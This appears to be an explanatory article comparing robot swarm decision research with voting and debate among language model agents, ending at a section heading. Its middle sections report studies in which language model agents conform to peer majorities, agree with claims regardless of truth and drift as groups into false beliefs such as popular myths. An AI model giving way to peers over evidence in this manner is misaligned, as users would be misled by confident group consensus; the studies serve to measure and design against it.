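# What robot swarm research predicts about language model agents that vote or debate

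## How robot swarms and groups of language model agents decide

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by sending short messages to nearby robots, with no central controller. For about two decades, engineers have studied how such a group can settle on one choice when each robot measures poorly and hears from only a few others. AI developers now face a similar problem with language model agents, which are programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read a task and produce answers or actions. Developers often put one question to several agents and combine the replies, through a vote or after a discussion, hoping the group will err less often than a single agent. Sometimes it does, but sometimes the agents all make the same mistake or a few of them sway the rest. Swarm research has models and experiments for all of these outcomes,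 but how useful they are for language model agents depends on how similar the two kinds of group are.

### Which colour covers more of the floor

In what swarm engineers call the best-of-n problem, a group must agree on the best of n options whose quality its members can only estimate. *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (Valentini, 2019) applies this formulation to choosing the shorter of two paths, picking a site, and finding the most common feature of an environment. A robot's "opinion" is the option it currently supports. The swarm has decided once a large majority of robots hold the same opinion, and it has reached consensus if all of them do.

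*Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception* (Kaiser, Potten and Hamann, 2023) simulates a standard example of a swarm decision. Twenty robots, each 7 cm across, drive around a walled arena two metres square. Black and white tiles cover the floor, and the swarm has to find out which colour is more common. Five times a second, each robot's sensor registers black or white for only the spot directly underneath it.

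Every robot repeats the same cycle. Suppose one supports black. It drives about at random for ten seconds on average and uses the share of that time it spent over black as its estimate of black's quality. It then broadcasts "black" once a second to robots within 70 cm. The broadcast lasts, on average, ten seconds multiplied by that share. Next, the robot listens for three seconds and stores the opinions of up to four neighbours. Last, it applies an update rule, the rule by which a member changes its opinion after hearing from peers, and goes back to measuring whichever colour it now supports.

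The multiplication matters most because it makes robots advertise the more common colour for longer. On a floor that is two-thirds black, a robot that supports black advertises for about 6.7 seconds and a robot that supports white for about 3.3. Even if the swarm starts evenly split, a robot therefore receives messages for black roughly twice as often as messages for white. *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues, 2016) describes the swarm as a filter that averages many noisy measurements. No robot computes the average, and each estimate affects only how long one robot advertises.

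### Three update rules

Take a robot that supports black and has stored four messages, three for white and one for black.

Under the voter model, the robot copies the opinion of one randomly chosen peer, so it has a three in four chance of switching to white. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) call this rule direct-switch in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*. Copying does not itself favor the better option, so if all robots advertised for equal times, the more popular opinion would usually win whether or not it was right.

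Under the majority rule, the robot adopts the most common opinion among the peers it hears, so here it is certain to switch to white. In the variant Valentini and colleagues used, the robot also counts its own opinion and keeps it if there is a tie. The count is then three for white and two for black, and the robot still switches. If it had heard only two for white and one for black, its own opinion would have tied the count at two each, and it would have stayed with black.

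Cross-inhibition comes from the way honeybees choose a nest. A message for the other option makes a committed member undecided, and only undecided members can be recruited. Our robot, which supports black, reads one message at random. There is a three in four chance that the message is for white, which would make the robot undecided. While undecided, it broadcasts nothing. At its next update it reads another message, and if its neighbours have not changed, it again has a three in four chance of reading one for white, which would recruit it. The probability that it supports white after two readings is therefore nine in sixteen, or 56%, compared with 75% after one reading in the voter model.

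Kaiser and colleagues describe the usual trade-off between the two older rules, in which the voter model is accurate but slow and the majority rule is faster but less accurate. Valentini and colleagues found the same trade-off in their models and used the majority rule to run the task on 100 real robots. Cross-inhibition attracts interest because it lets a swarm agree despite zealots, members that never change the opinion they broadcast. Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022) found this in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*.

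### Votes and ensembles

The simplest way to combine language model agents is a majority vote, which collects independent answers once, with no exchange between agents, and takes the most common. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) expresses this as the mode of the individual answers. A majority vote differs from the majority rule, which each robot applies repeatedly to the few neighbours it can receive messages from.

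Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A method called self-consistency uses this by sampling several chains of reasoning from one model and taking a vote on their conclusions. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) traces the theory behind the method to the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century. Under this theorem, if the members of a group vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the accuracy of the majority rises toward certainty as the group grows.

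A small made-up panel shows the size of the effect. Nine agents answer a question with two options, and each agent is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly k of them are right is C(9, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(9−k), where C(9, k) counts the ways to pick k agents out of nine. The majority is right when k is five or more, and the terms for five, six, seven, eight and nine add up as follows:

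0.066 + 0.176 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.134 = 0.980

If nine agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. Three such agents would reach 90% and five would reach 94%. The gain depends entirely on independence. If the nine agents always erred on the same questions, their vote would be right 80% of the time, the same as one agent.

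Independent agents also disagree often. Nine agents that are each right 80% of the time all give the right answer on only 13% of questions, and they are almost never all wrong, so a user would see at least one dissenter on about 87% of questions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) shows that as the panel grows, the chance that the majority is right and the chance that at least one agent dissents both approach certainty. They do so at the same rate when each agent's accuracy is 80%, and dissent approaches certainty faster when accuracy is lower. A split panel is therefore not a sign of a fault. An auditor has more reason to worry if nine such agents agree on nearly every question, because their errors cannot then be independent.

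An ensemble here means a group that takes its answers from different models instead of repeated runs of one, in the hope that models with different training make different mistakes. Ensembles usually combine their answers by vote too, so the arithmetic above applies to them under the same condition.

### Debate in rounds

In multi-agent debate, the agents answer, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds, usually ending in a vote. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) contrasts this with repeated sampling, in which all the samples for a vote can run in parallel, whereas each round of a debate depends on the output of the previous round.

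The procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the other copies' full replies in its next prompt and gives an updated response, and this second step is repeated. In one example, the agents had to count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the second agent's solution, the first reworked the sum and got 560. It adopted 595 a round later.

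Debate among three agents over two rounds, using the ChatGPT of early 2023, scored 81.8% on arithmetic problems, against 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0%, the vote 81.0% and the single agent 77.0%. The method spread because of these results, but they come from one old model and have margins of error of two to five points. A debate also generates more text than a vote with the same number of agents.

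Many variants followed. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and counted as debate only those in which two or more agents work on the same task and can oppose one another over multiple rounds, which excludes a single agent that criticises itself. Most designs were similar. In 81.5% of them, the agents within a debate were copies of one base model, in 72.2% every agent could see every other, and in 86.1% agents received each other's messages word for word. The designs differ more in how the debate ends. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) distinguishes a majority vote, a ruling by a separate judge agent, and consensus, where the discussion continues until no agent objects or it reaches a limit on rounds.

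### Matching the parts

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language model agents by a number of rounds and a network, which fixes who reads whom. In self-consistency, a voting method, each agent sees only its own previous response. In Mixture-of-Agents, each agent reads all the outputs of the previous round. Other networks give other forms of debate. A swarm also has a network and rounds of updating, so most of its quantities have a counterpart in a group of language model agents.

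| In a robot swarm | In a group of language model agents | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | First answer, before the agent sees any peer | Weak: robots measure different patches of floor, agents usually read the same question |
| Neighbourhood (robots within message range) | Visible peers (agents whose answers enter the prompt) | Good |
| Advertising time | Weight given to an answer | Weak: advertising time follows from a measurement, a model's stated confidence may not |
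| Zealot | Fixed or compromised agent | Good, if the agent really never revises |
| Shared sensor fault | Shared training data | Fair: both produce errors in common, but training errors vary more from question to question |
| Update rule | A model's response to its peers' answers | Weak: engineers write the robot's rule, and only experiments reveal the model's |

A language model agent's first answer is less like a robot's sensor reading than it seems. Two robots make different errors largely because they drove over different tiles, and each keeps collecting new readings until the decision is made. Nine copies of a model get the same question and have the same trained parameters. Unless they can search or run tools, they have no new observations to add in the second round.

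Developers can give agents separate evidence, which makes them more like a swarm, but the agents then have to share that evidence with each other. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports a test by the AI company Anthropic in which four agents had to reach a decision. The facts that all four held pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few agents held the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups from most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, while groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Robots in the floor task do not have this difficulty, because their readings are all of the same kind and the time a robot spends advertising automatically conveys the strength of its reading.

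In a plain debate, each reply appears once in the prompt whatever its quality, so there is no equivalent of a robot's advertising time. Some systems ask every agent for a confidence score and weight the votes by it. In a comparison that Tillmann reviews, the scheme that first corrected the scores for overconfidence did slightly better than the others. Robots don't need this correction because they set the length of a broadcast by counting sensor readings rather than by rating their own confidence.

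The update rule is the other weak point. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) note that agents in the classical models follow a fixed mathematical function, whereas a language model reads a description of its peers' views and writes a reply. In their tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when over 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer even when only a minority did. Language model agents also exchange reasons as well as opinions. Du and colleagues found cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer but the agents still reached the right one through debate. None of the three update rules can produce that by itself, because they only spread opinions that some member already holds. Robots can recover from such a state only by drawing a new opinion from the floor.

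A system of language model agents called a "swarm" does not necessarily work like a robot swarm. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, used OpenAI's Swarm, a framework for coordinating language model agents, to rebuild a classic simulation of flocking birds. Each agent applied one rule of movement instead of representing a bird, so each bird needed three prompts per step. The simulation took roughly 300 times as long as the ordinary version.

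### Forecasts, directions and warnings

Some pairings between robot swarms and language model groups are good, and others are weak. Swarm results can support three kinds of claim about language model groups, and each kind requires different evidence.

A quantitative forecast, such as the share of groups that will end in agreement, requires a model fitted to the system in question, even for robot swarms. Zakir and colleagues studied a version of the floor task with red and blue tiles, in simulation and with 50 physical robots. Their basic equations matched only the general behaviour of the simulated swarm. They got close numerical agreement after adding the time robots spend measuring and advertising.

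El and colleagues forecast the opinions of language model agents by adapting the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. In their version, an agent's next opinion depends on its neighbours' influence and its own leaning. They fitted the strengths of these influences to recorded discussions, mostly among 32 copies of a small model such as GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 8B. Given the opinions in one round, the fitted rule predicted the next round with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%, where predicting no change scores 50%. Given only the opening opinions, it predicted the later rounds with a balanced accuracy of 61% to 77%. Results were similar for a mixed group of 64 agents running GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 80% to 82% and 67% to 70% respectively.

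The fitted model also reproduced the overall mix of outcomes, such as lasting splits and reversed majorities, to within about three to five percentage points on average. It could not predict which outcome a particular group would reach, and repeated runs with identical agents, network and question often ended differently. Forecasts of this kind are therefore possible, but they are based on measurements of language models, and figures from robot experiments lack that support.

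A qualitative prediction gives only the direction in which a result will move, for instance that agents which hear more peers will agree sooner. It needs no fitted numbers, but it assumes that the same mechanism operates in robot swarms and groups of language model agents. Zakir and colleagues recommend reading comparisons between robots and natural systems such as insect colonies in mainly qualitative terms, and comparisons with language models need at least as much caution. Neighbourhoods and zealots match well between the two kinds of group, but predictions that rest on advertising time need to be tested first.

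Swarm results are easiest to apply to language models as a warning about what to measure, because this doesn't require the models to follow any swarm equation. Zakir and colleagues counted a decision as accurate if at least 75% of the swarm supported the better option at some point within a time limit. By that standard, the voter model often did well even when robots occasionally took opinions from zealots, tampered messages or their own sensors. But the swarm had not really agreed. It hovered near an even split, and chance fluctuations occasionally raised support for the better option to 75%. The same thing could happen in a debate between language models, and a record of the votes in every round is enough to check for it. If nine agents favor the right answer five to four after round two but reject it five to four after round three, the group's score on that question depends on when the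 designer chose to stop.

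## Checking whether language model agents respond to peers as swarm models assume

No engineer writes a language model's update rule, so a designer who wants to apply a swarm result first has to measure how the agents respond to their peers. This is easier than measuring how people respond, because the designer can put the same model in exactly the same situation hundreds of times.

### Measuring the response

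In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's simple version of the procedure, the prompt contained a yes/no question, a previous answer attributed to the model, and the percentage of its ten peers who had given the opposite answer. They varied that percentage from 0 to 100, sent each prompt 30 times and counted how often the model changed its answer. The model rarely changed its answer when few peers disagreed and usually changed it when nearly all did. The rate rose steeply in between, forming an S-shaped curve.

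Thirty repeats per condition give only a rough curve. If an agent changes its answer 50% of the time, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. With 200 repeats, it falls to 3.5 points. In the nine-agent example, each agent has eight peers, so anywhere from zero to eight of them can disagree with it, and its own previous answer can be right or wrong. Running these 18 conditions 200 times each takes 3,600 short calls per question. The test also needs a control with no peer message, because just asking a model to think again can change its answer.

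### A curve with one parameter

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, fitted an equation to curves of this kind. They showed an agent a list of all the other agents, each with a random name and one of two opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The opinions were just the letters k and z, so there was no reason to prefer either. The margin between the two camps, m, is the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. If 60% support k and 40% support z, m is 0.2. The probability that the agent chose k was close to

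P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is a standard S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, sets how strongly the agent follows the larger camp. If β is zero, the agent picks either option with equal probability. If β is very large, it always joins the larger camp, as under the majority rule. The voter model is the straight line P(m) = (1 + m)/2, and at an even split the curve for β = 1 has the same slope as that line. When the majority is small, an agent is therefore more likely to join it than the voter model predicts if β is above 1, and less likely if β is below 1.

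The equation fitted nine of the ten models, all released in 2023 or 2024. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority.

### Why agreement needs β above 1

In a large group, the margin stops changing when the share of agents that choose k equals the share that already hold it. The share that hold it is (1 + m)/2 and the share that choose it is P(m), so the margin settles where

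m = tanh(βm)

An even split, m = 0, always solves this equation. Whether a lasting majority also solves it depends on β. Because tanh(x) is less than x for any positive x, with β = 0.8, tanh(0.8m) is less than 0.8m, which is less than m, so no majority can last. If all the agents update at once from a margin of 0.5, the margin shrinks to 0.38, 0.29 and 0.23, and continues toward zero.

With β = 1.9, a margin of 0.1 grows to 0.19, 0.34, 0.57, 0.80 and 0.91, then settles at about 0.95, where 97% of the group hold the same opinion. β = 1 separates the two outcomes.

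A margin of 0.95 still leaves a few dissenters. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that chance fluctuations will soon convert them only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size. That threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In their simulations with 50 agents, groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

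A high β makes a group agree, but it strengthens whichever answer is ahead, whether right or wrong. Suppose that five of the nine agents in our example have chosen the wrong answer, and that each agent then looks at its eight peers and follows the curve with β = 1.9. An agent that is right sees three peers on its side and five against, and keeps the right answer 28% of the time. An agent that is wrong sees an even split and moves to the right answer half the time. The expected number of right agents falls from 4 to 3.6. The voter model is a martingale, so under it the expected number would stay at 4. If five agents had been right at the start, the curve would have raised the expected number to 5.4.

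### Critical group size

De Marzo and colleagues found that β falls as the group grows for most models. They define the critical group size as the size above which β is too low for the group to reach full agreement in a reasonable time. They estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. Critical size rose with a model's scores on standard benchmarks. They compared it with the limit of roughly 200 that anthropologists propose for informal human groups.

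*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) attributes the limit to how well a model reads a long list. The equation m = tanh(βm) does not contain the size of the group, so if β stayed constant above 1, a majority could sustain itself in a group of any size. Itkin repeated the measurement with the same prompt on six models. As the list grew, β fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B but stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, both from 2026, followed even weak majorities so reliably that β was too high to measure. When Itkin added the tally of the two camps to GPT-4o's prompt, β no longer fell as the list grew.

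De Marzo and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation, because models that followed majorities poorly could still say which letter was more common in a list. The two results are compatible, because GPT-4o can count when asked to but seems to count less reliably when asked for an opinion. Itkin's test is more direct because it keeps the decision task the same, although it also makes the prompt a sentence longer.

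Itkin's critical sizes are much larger, at about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo. This is partly because Itkin defines the critical size as the point where β falls to 1, and a group can lose full agreement at a much smaller size. Neither set of figures is a fixed property of a model. A designer with a large group can put the tally in the prompt. List length is unlikely to matter in a panel of nine, where each agent reads eight answers.

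### When the answers mean something

When the options are meaningless letters, a model can base its choice only on its peers' choices. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and a Gemini 4 model, on choices between the word a model preferred for a sentence and an alternative. When the alternative was a word the model sometimes produced, its answers shifted by 22 percentage points if one other participant chose that word and by 49 if ten did. With ten participants, the shift was 24 to 30 points for less natural alternatives and zero for far-fetched ones. No single value of β fits all these cases, and a test that uses only absurd wrong answers will make a panel look safer than it is.

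When language models change their answers in response to peers, they mostly adopt the peers' answer, as swarm rules assume. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found across 23 models that each additional wrong peer raised the rate of switching. When all the peers were wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, models that abandoned their answer switched to the option the peers had named 83.6% of the time.

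Swarm models also usually treat the two options alike, but language models often don't. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured what share of peers had to disagree with Gemini 1.5 Flash before it changed its answer half the time. On questions about attitudes, such as whether it had a positive feeling about green energy, the share was 63% when its answer was "Yes" and 93% when it was "No". On questions about values, "Yes" was the harder answer to change, at 85% compared with 63% for "No". The model therefore has no general preference for one word, and a designer has to measure both directions for the question at hand.

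This asymmetry can decide the outcome for a whole group. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran groups of 100 agents on a question for which agents switched from "Yes" when 55% of their peers disagreed, but from "No" only when 95% did. When 80% of the agents started with "No", every group reached consensus, usually within four or five rounds. When 80% started with "Yes" and every agent could see every other, no group reached consensus. In both cases, each minority agent saw about 80% of its peers disagree, which was enough to change a "Yes" but not a "No".

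Adding a constant h to the curve, so that P(m) = ½[tanh(βm + h) + 1], shows how a mild preference can build up. With h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses "Yes" 60% of the time. At β = 0.8, a group of such agents settles at about 79% "Yes" instead of staying near an even split. De Marzo and colleagues found such a strong preference for "Yes" that they used letters instead and swapped them at random. Experimenters can do the same in a debate over "A" or "B", provided the question itself doesn't favour one side.

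### Drift toward false beliefs

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured changes in confidence instead of changes of answer. It tested eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Each prompt presented a claim, a confidence level that the model appeared to have stated already, and a peer's confidence level. Both levels took seven values between 5% and 95%, and the peer's message had four wordings. The 45 claims were split equally between facts, popular myths and open questions. Including a control without a peer message, there were 73,080 exchanges. Dhayalkar calculated each new confidence level from the probabilities the model gave to the possible digits, which avoids the noise of sampling replies.

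Classical models of opinion averaging assume that an agent ends up between its own opinion and its peer's, so an agent at 35% that hears 65% should land in that range. Depending on the language model, 22% to 68% of updates landed outside it. The language models also shifted in the control, so much of this was not a reaction to the peer. Dhayalkar therefore counted only the updates that left the range in the opposite direction to the shift in the control, and these came to 4% to 38%.

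When the two opinions were at least 30 points apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer. This count is not corrected for the control, so the model's own shift may account for some of these updates. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) found no frontier model that spontaneously moved away from its peers, so the behaviour may occur mostly in small models.

The more serious departure from swarm models is that the agents' average confidence drifts. If an agent at 35% and an agent at 65% each hear the other and average equally, their mean stays at 50%. In Dhayalkar's tests, the mean often moved. For the smallest Qwen model, one exchange raised it by 23 percentage points on true claims and 25 on false ones, so the model was agreeing with claims regardless of whether they were true. Even a gain of 2 points a round would raise a group's average confidence in a myth from 30% to 90%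 in 30 rounds.

Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. Groups based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims. With Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in 83% of runs. Results from live groups of 12 agents were consistent with the simulations. Qwen2.5-7B groups finished with an average confidence of 73% in false claims, compared with 14% for Llama 3.1 8B groups. Model size did not explain the difference, because the smaller Qwen2.5-3B rejected the claims.

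These group runs used only two false claims, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that humans use 10% of their brains. They show that drift can lead a group to a false belief, but not how often it would. Average drift was also a poor predictor of the result. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence drifted slightly downward across all fifteen myths, yet its groups became more confident in the two they discussed. A designer therefore needs to know how agents respond at each level of confidence, on claims like those the group will face.

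Larger models can drift too, for a different reason. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) took the update rule out of the model. It stored each agent's opinion as a number, used one model call to put the number into words and another to turn the words back into a number, then updated the listener's opinion with a fixed equation. Groups of 20 behaved much as classical theory predicts. But when the agents were easily persuaded, small errors in translating between numbers and words accumulated. Groups that started with an average opinion of 0.50 ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The equation itself causes no drift, so the shift came from how the models wrote and read the messages.

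### Whether a measured rule predicts a live group

Language models may be too complex for swarm models to describe. They react to wording, plausibility and the order of a conversation, which a curve with one or two parameters leaves out. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) supports this objection. It tested whether groups of agents respond smoothly to changes in incentives, as simple population models assume, and found no group that did. However, that experiment concerned rewards and controls, and copying opinions may be a simpler behaviour.

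Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested the objection more directly. Their agents, all running the small model Mistral 7B, saw a political post and how many of the accounts they followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. The researchers measured how often a single agent shared the post over 200 queries in each condition, then simulated the network using random draws at those rates in place of the model. The simulation closely reproduced live runs with 1,000 agents, including the number of initial sharers needed for a post to reach half the network, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

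The forecast was accurate only when the measurement included the number of contacts as well as the fraction that had shared the post. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts shared it, which is the same fraction, the rate was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. A curve averaged over different numbers of contacts gave wrong forecasts, and so did one measured in a single large group. For a nine-agent panel, this means measuring β with eight peers rather than using a value from a group of 50.

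Baumann and Starnini's agents had no memory and exchanged no arguments, so they had little to respond to except the number of sharers. Evidence from fuller discussions is more mixed but still favourable. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted a standard model, in which each agent averages its peers' opinions with its own starting opinion, to the early rounds of a discussion and predicted the later rounds fairly well. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that the same model described DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 well but Mistral Large poorly. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), a simple regression on peers' answers fitted language model groups better than human ones, so people may be harder to describe this way.

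A rule that predicts each agent's next answer can still forecast the group poorly, because errors in each forecast round carry into the next. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tests this on 9,455 recorded discussions from experiments by El and colleagues. Adding the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual answers in all 16 settings, but it improved group forecasts only under some conditions. The objection that language model groups are unpredictable therefore fails as a general claim, but a designer still has to test the forecast against a few live runs.

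### Which swarm predictions survive

If a model's response changes with the number of peers, the β threshold still applies, provided the designer measures β at the number of peers each agent will see. The designer can't extrapolate from that measurement to other numbers, for example by assuming that a panel of 200 will behave like a panel of nine.

If agents respond to peers' answers based on how plausible they are, they will still tend to copy a majority, but mainly when its answer is believable. The warning from swarm research about popular errors then matters most for questions with a tempting wrong answer.

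If "yes" and "no" are not equally persuasive, a designer can no longer predict that the larger camp will usually win. The designer can still make a usable forecast by measuring separate curves for switching to "yes" and switching to "no", or avoid much of the problem by using neutral labels.

When agents move outside the range of opinions they heard, a connected network no longer guarantees that they will converge, though they still may. Under pure averaging, the gap between the most extreme opinions can never widen, but in Dhayalkar's live groups it widened in 6% to 26% of rounds.

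Drift undermines the swarm models' predictions most, because it weakens the link between where a group starts and where it ends. In Dhayalkar's simulations with the two smallest Qwen models, groups that began with an average confidence of 30% ended at the same level as groups that began at 70%. The network connecting the agents also made almost no difference, and stubborn agents mostly prevented agreement instead of winning the others over. The network can still matter in other settings. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) found that in live debates, more links between opposing camps helped opinions converge, as classical models predict, although the result also depended on the language model.

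Strong drift can also undo agreement. A swarm whose members only copy opinions stays unanimous once it agrees, but nine language model agents that all hold the right answer could abandon it in a later round, even with no dissenter to persuade them. Developers can check for this before using the panel by running a few extra rounds from a unanimous start on questions with known answers.

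## Working out how much shared errors cap a group's accuracy

The vote in the nine-agent example reaches 98% only if the agents' errors are independent. Keeping the agents apart until they have answered does not guarantee independence, because they can make the same mistake without communicating. Robots have this problem too when they measure similar things with similar sensors.

### How robots come to share errors

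Two robots that stand close together measure almost the same patch of floor, so the second robot's reading adds little information. In *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (Siemensma and Haghighat, 2024), robots about 3 cm long drove over a square metre of 25 steel tiles, 12 of which vibrated, and had to decide whether most of the tiles were vibrating. About 13% of readings were wrong. In simulation, larger swarms decided faster but no more accurately. Crowded robots spent more time avoiding one another, travelled less between readings and kept sampling the same areas. Trials with five to ten real robots gave a similar result. A computer search for the best settings arrived at one reading every 3.8 seconds, roughly the time a robot takes to cross a tile.

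The layout of the floor matters as well. If the vibrating tiles are scattered, a robot that moves one tile over gets a fresh reading, but if they form a block, it mostly gets the same reading again. The Moran index measures this clustering:

I = [average of (c_i − f)(c_j − f) over adjoining tiles] / [average of (c_i − f)² over all tiles]

Here c_i is 1 if tile i vibrates and 0 if it doesn't, and f is the share of tiles that vibrate. The index is close to 1 when similar tiles lie together, 0 when the layout is random and −1 when the two types alternate. Siemensma and Haghighat simulated five robots on floors of 100 smaller tiles, where the index was 0.88 for stripes, 0.73 for a diagonal split and −0.96 for an alternating pattern. Hand-picked settings, with a reading every two seconds, worked well on random and alternating floors but lost accuracy on clustered ones. The optimised settings did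 about equally well on all the floors.

A swarm that starts in one corner of its environment has a further problem, because all its readings may be off in the same direction. Raoufi, Romanczuk and Hamann (2023), in *Estimation of continuous environments by robot swarms*, had up to 40 small robots estimate the average brightness of a surface. They split the robots' average squared error into two parts:

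average squared error = (group mean − true value)² + spread of the estimates around the group mean

Averaging with neighbours brings the robots' estimates closer together but doesn't change the error of the group mean. The robots therefore spread out before averaging, while trying to stay within message range. In a comparison run where 40 robots wandered without regard to range, almost half lost contact with the main group within three minutes.

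### When every sensor has the same fault

Spreading the robots out does not help if their sensors all have the same fault. If every sensor misses 40% of black tiles but never mistakes a white tile for black, a floor that is 60% black looks 36% black to each robot, and the whole swarm chooses white. Adding robots or measuring for longer would make the swarm more certain of the wrong answer.

Robots that know how their sensors fail can correct for it. In Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli (2022), in *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors*, every robot in the swarm had a flawed sensor, but each knew how often its own was right. If a sensor is right with probability b on both colours, and the robot sees black in a share s of its readings, its estimate of the black share is

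(s + b − 1) / (2b − 1)

With sensors that are right 75% of the time (b = 0.75), a robot on a floor that is 95% black sees black 72.5% of the time, and the formula corrects this to 95%. The robots then averaged their estimates, giving more weight to those based on more information. In simulations of 100 robots on sparse networks, the median error stayed below 0.05, even when sensors were right little more than half the time.

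Robots that don't know how accurate their sensors are can check themselves against their neighbours. In *Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms*, Chin and Pinciroli (2024) gave each robot an assumed sensor accuracy, which it adjusted whenever its estimate differed too much from its neighbours' estimates. In simulations with 20 robots, up to half of them overconfident about their sensors, the swarm did as well as one with no miscalibrated robots, as long as only the miscalibrated robots adjusted. When every robot could adjust, the method still helped, but overconfident robots sometimes pulled correct ones into error because their estimates carried far more weight. When the whole swarm was miscalibrated in the same way, the check didn't help, because the robots already agreed. It also made no difference in short trials with eight real robots,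 which the researchers attribute to the robots having made a twentieth as many observations as in simulation.

Robots therefore need information from outside the swarm to handle a fault they all share. In *BayesCPF*, Chin and Pinciroli (2025) studied sensors that all deteriorate during a mission. Each robot tracked its sensor's accuracy using its readings, its initial calibration and an expected rate of decline. If the initial calibration was right, the estimates were nearly as good as those of robots told their true accuracy, even when the expected rate of decline was wrong. The method failed once the sensors were right only half the time, because their readings then held no information about the floor.

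Nine copies of a language model resemble the swarm in which every robot has the same fault. If they all learned the same misconception, comparing their answers will not expose it. If most but not all of them make the error, they can still outvote the correct minority. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "confabulation consensus". Running code or consulting a source gives the agents evidence that does not depend on their shared training.

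### Counting the same evidence twice

Communication can also create shared errors. The vibration-sensing robots used a Bayesian method. Each robot counts vibrating and non-vibrating readings, including those it receives from others, and uses the counts to calculate how likely each answer is. This works if every message reports a new reading. If a robot broadcasts its belief instead, that belief already includes readings its listeners have counted, so they count those readings again.

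Suppose a robot starts with no preference and counts ten readings, six vibrating and four not. The method gives a 73% probability that most tiles vibrate. If other robots send the same ten readings back, they add no new information about the floor, but counting them again raises the probability to 81%, and a third count raises it to 86%.

Siemensma and Haghighat nevertheless found a use for such messages. In one version of their method, robots broadcast a random mixture of their latest reading and their current belief, with more weight on the belief as evidence accumulated. With well-chosen settings, this cut decision times by about 17% on the harder floors without reducing accuracy, but poor settings made the swarm decide much faster and often wrongly. Chin and colleagues avoided the problem by having robots pass on only the estimates they made from their own readings. A designer of a language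 model panel can do the same by counting each agent's first answer rather than its revised one, which may repeat a peer's evidence.

### From error correlation to effective votes

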